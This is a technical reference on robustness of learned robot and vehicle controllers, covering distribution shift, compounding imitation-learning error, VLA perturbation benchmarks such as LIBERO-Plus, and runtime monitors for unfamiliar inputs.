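# Out-of-distribution failure, interpretability and adversarial robustness in safety-critical learned control

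## Learned controllers and the three questions asked of them

A controller turns a machine's measurements into commands, such as the throttle setting of a car, the rotor speeds of a drone or the joint angles of a robot arm. In a learned controller, a neural network does some or all of that work. Its behaviour comes from fitting millions or billions of parameters to data, whereas a conventional controller follows equations that an engineer chose. A system is safety-critical if its malfunction can injure people or do other serious damage, as with aircraft, cars, reactors and ventilators. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a key reason for using machine learning in such systems is flexibility in open worlds, meaning environments that nobody has fully mapped or modelled in advance. Open worlds also make these systems hard to vouch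 for, because no test programme can cover every situation that will arise.

### One camera frame, two routes

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses two hypothetical machines as examples, a drone that delivers parcels in a city and a robot arm that does household chores. The drone has a modular stack. Perception software identifies the objects in a camera frame, perhaps a tree and a second drone, and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software extrapolates the second drone's path over the next few seconds. A planner picks a trajectory that avoids both objects, and a low-level controller turns the trajectory into rotor commands. Driving systems traditionally have the same four stages, with the controller operating the steering, throttle and brakes (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026).

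The stages run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for a four-rotor drone of about 30 Hz for object detection, 2 Hz for 3D map updates, 10 Hz for the planner and 200 Hz for the flight controller. The flight controller therefore issues about twenty commands per plan, and the plan may be based on a map half a second old.

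The robot arm has no such chain. A single network, trained as a whole, takes the camera image and outputs the motor action. Between image and action there are only activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the layer before, so an engineer has no list of detected objects to check when the arm fails. In the drone's case, if it clips a branch, an engineer can check the log to see whether the perception module listed the tree. If it did, the fault lies in a later module. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of modular driving systems.

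Many real systems fall between the two. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, because driving networks with this label often keep plenty of internal structure and differ from older stacks mainly in how training ties the parts to the final driving behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues note that conventional algorithms also serve as safety layers and fallbacks around learned policies.

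Both machines carry out a policy, a function that maps observations to actions. Gammelli and colleagues write it as u(t) = π(x(t), t), where x is the state of the machine, u the command and π the policy. When sensors cannot measure the whole state, the policy uses the measured output instead. Operation is closed-loop because each command changes the next observation. If a gust of wind pushes a robot aside, a policy that picks each move from the current position steers it back, whereas a robot replaying a fixed list of moves misses its goal.

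Feedback can also make errors grow. Suppose a network has learned to drive by imitating a human. A small steering error gives the camera a slightly unfamiliar view, which makes the next output a little worse, and the car ends up in places the human never visited. A test on separate images would not reveal this problem, because the error builds over the rollout (one complete run of the task).

### What an engineer can read off a conventional controller

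The PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative) runs everything from industrial furnaces to drones. It computes an error e(t), the gap between the desired and the measured value, and sets the command to

u(t) = P·e(t) + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

A PID controller has three gains, one for each term. The P term responds to the present error, the I term to accumulated past error and the D term to the error's rate of change.

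Gammelli and colleagues work through a case with I = 0, in which the controller directly sets the acceleration of a mass. Think of a drone holding its height. Putting the command into the equation of motion gives an error made up of terms that evolve as exp(λt), where

λ = −D/2 ± ½√(D² − 4P)

The error decays to zero when both values of λ have negative real parts, which requires P and D to be positive. With P = 4 and D = 5, λ is −1 and −4, so the error does so from any starting point; if D = 0 instead, the mass oscillates forever. An engineer can work this out without flying the drone. The proof covers only the equation, which leaves out a real drone's motor limits and sensor noise, but an engineer can list those omissions and deal with them one at a time.

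A neural network has nothing comparable for an engineer to read. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent robot policies of this kind have three to seven billion parameters, and no engineer assigned a function to any of them. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that safety engineers normally start from a written specification, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and have reviewers check the match. A network has no specification beyond its training data, and nobody can trace "brake for pedestrians at dusk" to particular parameters. The paper cites an analysis of automotive software in which about 40% of software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models.

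The National Academies contrast a 5% error rate, which counts as excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the targets set by the most demanding safety standards, which are failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because a misread image does not necessarily cause a crash. But the figures differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, and the Academies doubt that statistical learning alone can close the gap.

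### Distribution shift and functional uncertainty

Training data are a sample from some set of conditions. Write x for an input, such as a camera image, y for the correct answer, and p(x, y) for how often each pair turns up. Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution in training and in use, and engineers call data from the shifted conditions out-of-distribution, or OOD. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

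p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y | x) = p(y)·p(x | y)

The three standard forms of shift differ in which factor moves.

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). In the drone example, engineers train a vision model on daytime images and the drone then flies at night. The images change, but a tree should still be labelled a tree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists more mundane causes: a blurred camera, a mounting that comes loose and vibrates, fog thicker than the designers planned for, and a car designed for American roads but imported into Britain.

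Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y). Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more people on the streets. Pedestrians look the same in both countries, but the same image is now more likely to show one. Suppose an ambiguous shape is fifty times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when none is. If 1% of the image regions that the detector examines contain a pedestrian, the probability that a region with that shape contains one is about 34%. If 5% do, it is about 72%. A detector that still assumes the 1% rate will miss people in the second country.

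Concept shift changes p(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct output. A learned model might predict how the drone responds to rotor commands; as the motors wear, the same command produces a different motion and the predictions become less accurate. Sinha and colleagues use the term broadly, for fundamental changes in the process that generates the data. Hodge and colleagues reserve it for cases where p(x) stays the same and only the labelling changes. The worn motors do not fit this narrower definition exactly, because a drone that responds differently also visits different states, which changes p(x). Shifts also differ in timing, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, distinguishes those already present when a run starts from those that begin partway through.

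Sinha and colleagues distinguish distribution shift, a relation between two populations of data, from functional uncertainty. Functional uncertainty concerns where a particular trained network's individual outputs deserve confidence. A network may fail without any shift, on a rare input that its finite training sample barely covered, and it may also handle inputs from a shifted distribution well. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but the network may never have learned it, even if it appears in a few training images.

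Neither idea is enough to determine whether the drone will crash. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue for a system-level view, which assesses the competence of the whole machine in its feedback loop. Missing an unfamiliar bird far away probably does no harm, while missing a nearby tree at high speed can cause a crash. Errors also come in runs. Training mixes images from many trips in many kinds of weather, but a single trip usually has only one kind, so a network that fails in fog is likely to fail frame after frame.

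The drone's own behaviour can also shift the data. If engineers record how other aircraft react to a slow, cautious drone and then let it fly aggressively, the recordings are no longer a good guide to how other aircraft will react. But a whole machine has remedies that a network alone lacks. It can avoid manoeuvres for which it has little data, or land somewhere safe when its detector becomes unreliable. Mohseni and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating safety as a property of the system and dependability as a property of the component.

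### Three questions about one drone

It is hard to establish how a learned controller behaves in conditions unlike its training, how it responds to inputs chosen to make it fail, and what its internal computations represent. The National Academies list all three problems among the obstacles to using machine learning in safety-critical systems. A single network can have all three, but they require different tests.

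Suppose the drone has to land on a marked pad in a back garden. One morning snow covers half the pad, and no training image showed snow. This is a rare input. The quantity to measure is an average over conditions as they actually occur,

E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the conditions of use,

where f is the network and the loss is a number that grows with the error. Testers estimate it by flying, or simulating, many gardens in many kinds of weather and counting the bad landings.

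Now a neighbour lays a printed sheet on the lawn and the drone comes down in the pond. Researchers call such a sheet an adversarial patch. The average is nearly useless here, since the pattern on the sheet would practically never arise by accident. What counts is the worst case,

max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x + δ), y),

where δ is a change to the input and Δ is the set of changes within the attacker's reach. Testers have to search for the worst δ much as an attacker would, and the answer means little until they state what Δ contains. The Academies illustrate the danger with a photograph of a school bus. After a change too small for the human eye to notice, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled it an ostrich. Mohseni and colleagues accordingly keep adversarial error apart from distributional error, and both apart from generalisation error, the ordinary error rate on fresh data from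 the training distribution.

In the remaining case, the drone lands correctly in all of 1,000 test gardens. The landing may depend on the marking on the pad or on the green lawn around it, which every test garden had. Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem for the robot arm, where a network that recognises pans by the kitchen behind them can fail on a pan on a sofa. The drone's perfect score is consistent with either cue, so finding out which one it uses requires varying the scene one element at a time or examining the network's activations, for instance with a probe, a simple model trained to read a property from them.

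### VLA models and language model agents

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by fine-tuning a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines VLAs as models that require visual observations and an instruction in ordinary language as inputs. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) uses the simplest form of the policy, aₜ = π(oₜ, l), where one observation and one instruction give one action. Kadam and Parsa give a fuller version, π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ includes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and Aₜ is a chunk of several future actions.

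The term VLA dates from RT-2, a 2023 model with 55 billion parameters that wrote robot actions as text tokens and made one to three decisions a second. One way around that slowness is to output actions in chunks. NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 outputs 16 actions at a time and executes them at 120 Hz, so a full chunk lasts about 0.13 seconds. According to Kadam and Parsa, chunking also reduces the build-up of errors. Its drawback is that the robot acts on an old image while it executes a chunk.

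A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools or robot skills. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and instructions, carries out each call and returns the result. This loop is also closed, so when an agent deletes a file, the next directory listing is different. Some robots combine the two designs. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical systems in which one model writes a subtask in words and a separately trained policy moves the arm. PaLM-E, a model with 562 billion parameters, served as this kind of planner and never controlled motors directly.

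| | Classical controller | VLA model | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A few measured quantities, such as height and speed | Camera images, an instruction, joint readings | Instructions, tool results, files and web pages, sometimes images |
| Actions | Motor commands, often hundreds a second | Motor actions, usually in chunks | Tool calls and messages |
| Training data | None; an engineer sets the gains | Web images and text, then robot demonstrations | Very large text collections, then further training on tasks |
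| Access to weights | No weights; every gain is visible | Open for some models, closed for others | Open for some models; for many, only a provider's interface |

Much of what outsiders can measure depends on the last row. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA trained on 970,000 robot episodes, has public weights and runs at about 6 Hz on one consumer graphics card, so anyone with that card can record its activations. Google's Gemini Robotics keeps its backbone in the cloud and only an action decoder on the robot, and Kadam and Parsa found neither a parameter count nor a description of how the two parts connect.

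The drone's designers can list the kinds of weather in their training images, but the National Academies consider the range of intended environments harder to characterise for foundation models, the networks underlying both VLAs and agents, because their training data are so broad. "Out-of-distribution" then no longer has a clear meaning, since nobody can say with much precision what the distribution was. The Academies add that existing methods of mathematical verification do not scale well enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models.

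### When a measurement carries over

Researchers developed many of the available measurements on image classifiers, driving networks and fairly small control policies. These measurements may not work on a VLA or a language model agent, so each case has to be checked, and three tests help with that.

The quantity must be defined for the new system. Given a measure of distance, one can compute how far a camera image is from a set of training images. But for an agent that reads email and whose developer has not disclosed its training data, it is unclear what one would measure the distance to.

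Someone must also be able to compute the quantity with the access they have. A probe, for example, needs the model's activations. Anyone can get these from OpenVLA, but when a model is behind a provider's interface, generally only the provider can.

Finally, the measurement must predict failures in use, which it may not do even if it is well defined and easy to compute. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports an uncertainty score that responded to disruptions in the time order of the input but did no better than chance at flagging kinds of action absent from training.

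These three tests were devised for this reference, and no standards body has endorsed them. Documentation is often enough to settle definition and access, but testing prediction requires running an experiment on the new system and counting its failures. Where nobody has run that experiment, the claim that a measurement transfers is an inference from the similarity between two kinds of system, and it deserves less weight than an experimental result.

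## Task success when conditions differ from training

The easiest way to test a learned controller is offline. Engineers set aside some recorded demonstrations, give the policy each observation, and measure how closely its actions match the demonstrator's. Users care about task success, the share of rollouts in which the robot finishes the job. A policy can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

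In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of a VLA model called ABot-M0, each built on a different vision-language model, and ran every version for 10,000 episodes in a simulator of two-armed robots. Two versions finished training with almost the same average error on the demonstrations (0.000955 and 0.000958) but completed 85.5% and 83.8% of their episodes. Another two finished near 0.00111 and completed 80.6% and 83.8%. These errors are on training data and come from one training run per version, so they are weak evidence about any particular pair. The gaps in completion rate are also small, though in theory they can be far larger.

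### How errors add up over a run

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. An expert policy π* demonstrates a task and a learned policy π imitates it for T steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. The per-step error ε is the probability that π picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

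J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time in the offline test. If its mistakes stayed isolated, a run would contain Tε = 0.1 of them on average. Under the bound, the extra cost can be as high as T²ε = 10.

Expected loss can grow with the square of the run's length when a policy cannot undo its mistakes. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake takes the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, so that step and every later one fail. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. On average, the policy loses about 4.9 steps per run, roughly fifty times the 0.1 that the offline test suggests. Doubling the run to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss, to 18.8. Another policy with the same offline accuracy might recover at once from every mistake and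 lose only 0.1 steps per 100. The offline test cannot distinguish the two policies because it contains no states reached through a mistake.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as min{H, εH²}, where H is the number of steps, because the total loss over H steps cannot exceed H. With ε = 0.001, the two terms are equal at 1,000 steps, and beyond that the bound guarantees nothing. A policy that acts six times a second, as OpenVLA does, reaches 1,000 steps in under three minutes.

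Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the demonstrations. They then run that policy, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have chosen there. The engineers add the labelled states to the dataset, train a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the policy that did best in validation. In early rounds the expert can control the system part of the time, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one never visits. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

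Its guarantee has a different form:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·T·ε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays fixed as runs get longer, the extra cost grows with T rather than T². For 100 steps and ε_N = 0.001, the middle term is 0.1 if u = 1 and 0.5 if u = 5. In practice ε_N may exceed the offline ε, because the states a learner reaches by mistake can be harder to label correctly than the expert's own. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

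How quickly errors grow with the number of steps therefore depends on u. If a robot arm nudges a cup, an expert can grasp it again within a few steps, so u is small. If a drone clips a branch and falls, no expert can recover, so u is as large as the number of steps remaining and quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, neither DAgger nor any other algorithm can beat quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

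Real tasks are often easier than the worst case. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, gives a robot five instructions in a row and stops at the first failure. Ma and colleagues ran 1,000 such sequences with ABot-M0, which completed the first instruction in 889 and all five in 571. Among the sequences still running, the share that completed the next instruction stayed between 88% and 90%, so earlier steps did not visibly reduce success on later ones. ABot-M0 had trained in the test environment. *MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports CALVIN results for policies that had not. For π0, a widely used VLA model, the same share fell from 93.8% on the first instruction to 88.0% on the fifth. Accumulating error could explain this fall, but so could harder instructions late in the sequence.

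A policy's own notes can also differ from the text it was trained on. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, describe a result about MEM, a robot policy that keeps written notes on its progress. MEM performed worse with a full list of past subtasks than with a short summary, reportedly because repeated failed attempts produced lists unlike any in the demonstrations.

### How a perturbation benchmark is built

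DAgger addresses unfamiliar states that the policy reaches through its own actions. Researchers use perturbation benchmarks to study changes the policy doesn't cause, such as a moved camera or a differently laid table. They start with tasks the policy already performs well, change one thing at a time, check that the task is still possible, and measure success again.

The usual starting point for testing VLA models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with identical instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see, so a policy can score above 90% by repeating memorised movements.

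The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes five things: the look and size of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. Each change is limited in size, and the altered task must still make sense and be feasible for the robot, because failure on an impossible task would not be evidence of a flaw in the policy. Each task was run 50 times. Policies that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to near zero when objects moved or the task changed slightly. The exception was π0.5, the successor to π0, which scored 38% on the Goal suite with objects moved, where OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%.

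Zhou and colleagues also moved the target object by gradually larger distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units, whereas π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. Testing at several distances is more useful than reporting a single score because it shows how much change a policy tolerates.

Later scores on LIBERO-PRO are higher but still low. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) averaged success over position changes and task changes in all four suites. OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, and π0.5 scored 11%. The best version of their method, which trains the part of the network that produces actions before it sees any instructions, scored 27%. Its results ranged from 62% on the Spatial suite to 10% on the Goal suite with objects moved. Xu and colleagues attribute a low score on those Goal tasks mostly to the robot hitting obstacles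 while following the instruction correctly.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a much larger test. They generated 500 variants for each of the four suites under each of seven factors, 14,000 candidates in total. They then ran several existing policies on the candidates, removed the variants that all or most policies solved, and balanced the rest across subtypes, ending with 10,030 tasks.

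| Factor | What changes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance up to twice the original, position on a sphere around the scene, orientation by 2° to 10° | 1,599 |
| Robot starting state | Initial joint positions | 1,550 |
| Language | Longer, indirect or reworded instructions | 1,537 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 1,076 |
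| Sensor noise | Motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog, textured glass | 1,601 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a new pose for the target | 1,525 |

Each task also has a difficulty level based on how many of four reference policies solved it, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none). A policy with a different design may therefore solve a level 5 task easily.

Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose reduced success the most. π0 scored 94.2% on standard LIBERO, 13.8% with the camera moved and 6.0% with the arm starting from a different pose, but 85.0% under new lighting. The camera result depends partly on hardware, because moving the external camera doesn't change the view from a camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, scored 56.4% on the camera tasks with an extra wrist camera and 10.4% without one.

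A high score in one category does not necessarily mean that the policy handles that kind of change well. OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.5% on reworded instructions, but rewording would not affect a policy that does not use its instructions. Fei and colleagues found that deleting the instruction altogether barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite.

The benchmark also shows that practice in the standard scenes helps little with changes not found in them. RIPT-VLA starts from OpenVLA-OFT and continues training on its own rollouts, using a reward for finishing the task instead of DAgger's expert labels. This raised the score on the standard tasks slightly, from 97.1% to 97.5%, but the score on LIBERO-Plus fell from 69.6% to 68.4%.

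Outside the laboratory, several conditions usually change together. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance, and it is negative exactly when

s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀)·(s₀₁/s₀₀)

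If two changes act independently and each leaves 80% of the original success, together they leave 64%. The measure was consistently negative, so pairs of changes left less success than they would have if they acted independently. Tests that vary one factor at a time will therefore overestimate success in a scene where several factors have changed.

### Scores in 2026

Ma and colleagues tested the version of ABot-M0 built on Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. It completed 1,935 of 2,000 standard LIBERO episodes (96.75%) and, with no further training, 8,027 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks (80.03%). On the standard Object suite, it succeeded in all 500 episodes. With no failures in 500 independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.6%, but only under the conditions tested. On the perturbed version of the Object suite, it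 failed 16.6% of the time.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tested policies on a fixed sample of 1,506 perturbed tasks from LIBERO-Plus. Their own design, JAM, trains a policy to predict features of future camera images as well as actions. Its best version scored 81.1% on the perturbed tasks, compared with 96.6% on standard LIBERO. They also compared two existing policies, FastWAM, which is built on a video generator, and ImageWAM, which is built on an image editor. FastWAM scored higher than ImageWAM on the standard tasks (97.0% to 92.9%) but lower on the perturbed ones (55.3% to 65.3%).

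| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Starting state | Lighting | Layout | All LIBERO-Plus tasks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 28.5% | 15.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 68.9% | 53.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 74.2% | 69.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| MemoryVLA++ | 98.4% | 36.4% | 68.9% | 93.8% | 83.8% | 73.1% | Shi and colleagues |
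| ABot-M0 (Qwen3.5-4B) | 96.75% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 79.1% | 80.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| JAM (Qwen3.5-2B) | 96.6% | 80.8% | 61.4% | 93.8% | 84.5% | 81.1%, on 1,506 tasks | Yu and colleagues |

The last five policies' scores span about four points on standard LIBERO and more than 27 on LIBERO-Plus. The strongest of them have improved much on camera and starting-state changes, but most still score lowest on these changes.

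### What the score depends on

The size and type of the changes matter more than the name of the category. π0 scored 0 on LIBERO-PRO when objects moved and 68.9% on the object-layout tasks of LIBERO-Plus. These results are compatible because the LIBERO-Plus category mixes scenes where the target has moved with scenes that only contain extra objects. Fei and colleagues found that moved targets cut π0's success sharply, while extra objects barely reduced it. Neither score alone measures π0's robustness to a rearranged table. Fei and colleagues also removed the variants that most policies solved, so LIBERO-Plus is harder than a random sample from the same ranges, and its scores do not estimate the success rate on such a sample.

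Averaging makes a smaller difference. Ma and colleagues distinguish a pooled rate, which divides all successes by all trials, from a mean over groups:

pooled = Σsₜ / Σnₜ  mean of groups = (1/K)·Σ(sₜ/nₜ)

where group t has sₜ successes in nₜ trials and there are K groups. Lighting and background are the easiest categories for ABot-M0 and also the smallest, so they count for less in the pooled rate. Its pooled score is 80.0%, but the mean of its seven category scores is 81.2%. JAM gets 81.1% pooled and 81.2% as a mean of categories. One method puts JAM about a point ahead and the other makes it a tie.

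That one-point lead is within sampling error. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a success rate p over n independent trials is p ± 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n). The margin is about ±0.8 points for ABot-M0's 10,030 tasks and ±2.0 points for JAM's 1,506.

These intervals leave out two sources of variation. Both teams ran each LIBERO-Plus task only once, so their results cannot distinguish a task that a policy always fails from one that it fails half the time. In ABot-M0's records, 101 tasks had duplicate entries, and for three of them one entry recorded a success and another a failure. The effect on the overall success rate is tiny (80.01% to 80.04%), but an engineer who wants to know whether a particular camera position is safe needs repeated runs at that position. The intervals also describe one trained network, not the method used to train it. Ma and colleagues tested another VLA model, LingBot-VLA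 2.0, on 5,000 simulated episodes. The developers' released weights succeeded in 89.7% of episodes, and a version that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned from the same foundation model succeeded in 57.8%.

If a policy has been trained on moved cameras and blurred images, a test that uses those perturbations mostly measures how well it handles new examples of familiar changes. Fei and colleagues produced more than 20,000 runs for training by replaying standard LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the successful ones. To avoid exact overlap with the LIBERO-Plus test, they used different textures and noise settings, and camera angles that differed by 5°. After training on these data, one version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 67.9% to 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus.

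A total success rate can hide whether a policy was trained on the LIBERO-Plus training data. Shi and colleagues report that MemoryVLA++, a policy that stores past observations and predicts future ones, scores 73.1% without that data and 82.7% with it.

| Category | Without LIBERO-Plus training data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 36.4% | 96.8% |
| Sensor noise | 63.5% | 96.0% |
| Background | 90.6% | 97.0% |
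| Lighting | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Object layout | 83.8% | 78.6% |
| Language | 88.7% | 71.0% |
| Robot starting state | 68.9% | 49.7% |

MemoryVLA++'s overall score rose from 73.1% to 82.7%, but most of the gain came from the camera and noise categories, and its scores fell in three others. The training data that Fei and colleagues describe contain no altered starting states, and their altered layouts only add objects, without moving the target. The starting-state tasks and the layout tasks with a moved target therefore still test unfamiliar kinds of change. MemoryVLA++ fell by 19 points on starting states and by 5 on layout overall, whereas OpenVLA-OFT and π0 improved in both categories after similar training.

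Shi and colleagues also evaluated MemoryVLA++ every 10,000 training steps and reported the best result. Selecting the best of several versions by test score tends to overstate the policy's performance, because the same test is used for both selection and evaluation.

### Trials on physical robots

Hardware trials are slow, so the samples are small. Shi and colleagues compared four policies on six short tasks, such as stacking cups and putting an egg in a pan. Each policy had 100 trials, with 15 on each of five tasks and 25 on the sixth. MemoryVLA, the predecessor of MemoryVLA++, averaged 85% success, and the next best policy, CogACT, averaged 76%.

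For small samples the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple formula. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

MemoryVLA inserted a circle in 13 of 15 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 96% for its success rate. Over all 100 trials, it succeeded 85 times (77% to 91%) and CogACT succeeded 76 times (67% to 83%). The difference is nine points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +20, so MemoryVLA is probably better, but these trials do not rule out equal success rates. A team would need about 300 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

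A robot's success percentage is hard to interpret without a trial count. Yin and colleagues report that their policy succeeded in 58.3% and 70.0% of trials on two tasks for a physical two-armed robot. A rate of 58.3% could mean 7 successes in 12 trials, with an interval from 32% to 81%, or 35 in 60, with an interval from 46% to 70%. On longer tasks, most with only 10 trials, Shi and colleagues gave points for each completed step. MemoryVLA's 83% on those tasks is therefore an average score rather than the share of runs it finished, and neither formula above applies.

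Their results also allow a rough check on whether rankings from simulation hold on hardware. SimplerEnv, in the third column, is a simulator meant for evaluating real-robot policies.

| Policy | LIBERO, simulated | SimplerEnv, simulated | Physical robot, six short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.9% | 4.2% | 31% |
| CogACT | 93.2% | 57.3% | 76% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 68.4% | 72% |
| MemoryVLA | 96.5% | 71.9% | 85% |

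The same policies ranked first and last in both simulators and on the physical robot. Only CogACT and π0 swapped places, and on the robot just 3 successes in 100 trials separated them. Absolute scores agreed much less well. OpenVLA almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv but completed nearly a third of the physical tasks. This is thin evidence that simulation and hardware agree, because it covers only four policies, the team that ran the trials had designed the winner, and the policies were trained on different data for each setting. A stricter check would test the same trained network in matching simulated and physical scenes.

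There is even less evidence for perturbed conditions. Ma and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested only in simulation. Shi and colleagues varied the conditions on a physical robot for two of their longer tasks. They changed backgrounds, lighting, objects and containers, added distractors and occlusions, and found only minor drops in performance. They did not test a moved camera on the robot, although in simulation that change hurt both MemoryVLA and MemoryVLA++ most.

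## Alarms for unfamiliar inputs during operation

Before a robot is deployed, perturbation benchmarks estimate how often it will fail if its camera moves. Engineers use a runtime monitor to detect such a change during operation. This component watches the system and raises an alarm when failure looks likely.

A monitor has three parts. The score turns the current input, or the run so far, into a number that should rise when there is trouble. The threshold is the value the number must reach to set off the alarm. The response is what the machine does next, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. Any of these parts can fail. For example, when a delivery drone flies into fog, the score may barely change, or may rise but stay below a badly chosen threshold. Even if the alarm sounds in time, it may trigger a landing manoeuvre that needs the fogged camera.

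### How to score an input

The cheapest score uses numbers that a classifier already computes. Its last layer produces one number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score is 1 − max pₖ, which is high when no class stands out. Suppose a driving network knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians. An image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 gets a top probability of 93.6%, so its score is 0.064. The probabilities must add up to 1 over those three classes, so when the network sees a horse, it has to divide the probability among car, cyclist and pedestrian, and it need not do so evenly. Confidence can also grow as the input gets stranger. If the last layer is linear with no constant terms, and an odd image produces features twice as large, the logits become 8, 2 and 0 and the top probability rises to 99.7%.

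Many control policies have no softmax, because they output continuous motor actions. A distance between activations works for them too. Engineers take the activations h(x) of some layer, compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the training data, and score a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

d²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

The covariance matrix scales each direction by its normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an image lies 5 units from the mean on both. The first feature adds 25 to d², and the second adds 0.25. For a classifier, engineers usually measure the distance to each class's mean and use the smallest. The choice of layer matters a lot. The distance cannot reveal fog if the layer's activations do not respond to it, and a layer that responds to wallpaper will cause alarms in every newly decorated kitchen.

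Ensemble disagreement needs several networks. Engineers train M copies from different random starting points, run all of them on the same input, and measure the spread of their outputs around the mean output f̄:

U(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(x) − f̄(x)‖²

On a familiar road, five steering networks might output 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees, which gives a variance of U = 0.4. On a snowy road they might output −10, 4, 12, 0 and −6 degrees, which gives U = 59.2. Training should make the networks agree on familiar inputs, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones. Because they share training data, however, they can also make the same mistake, which keeps U low. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

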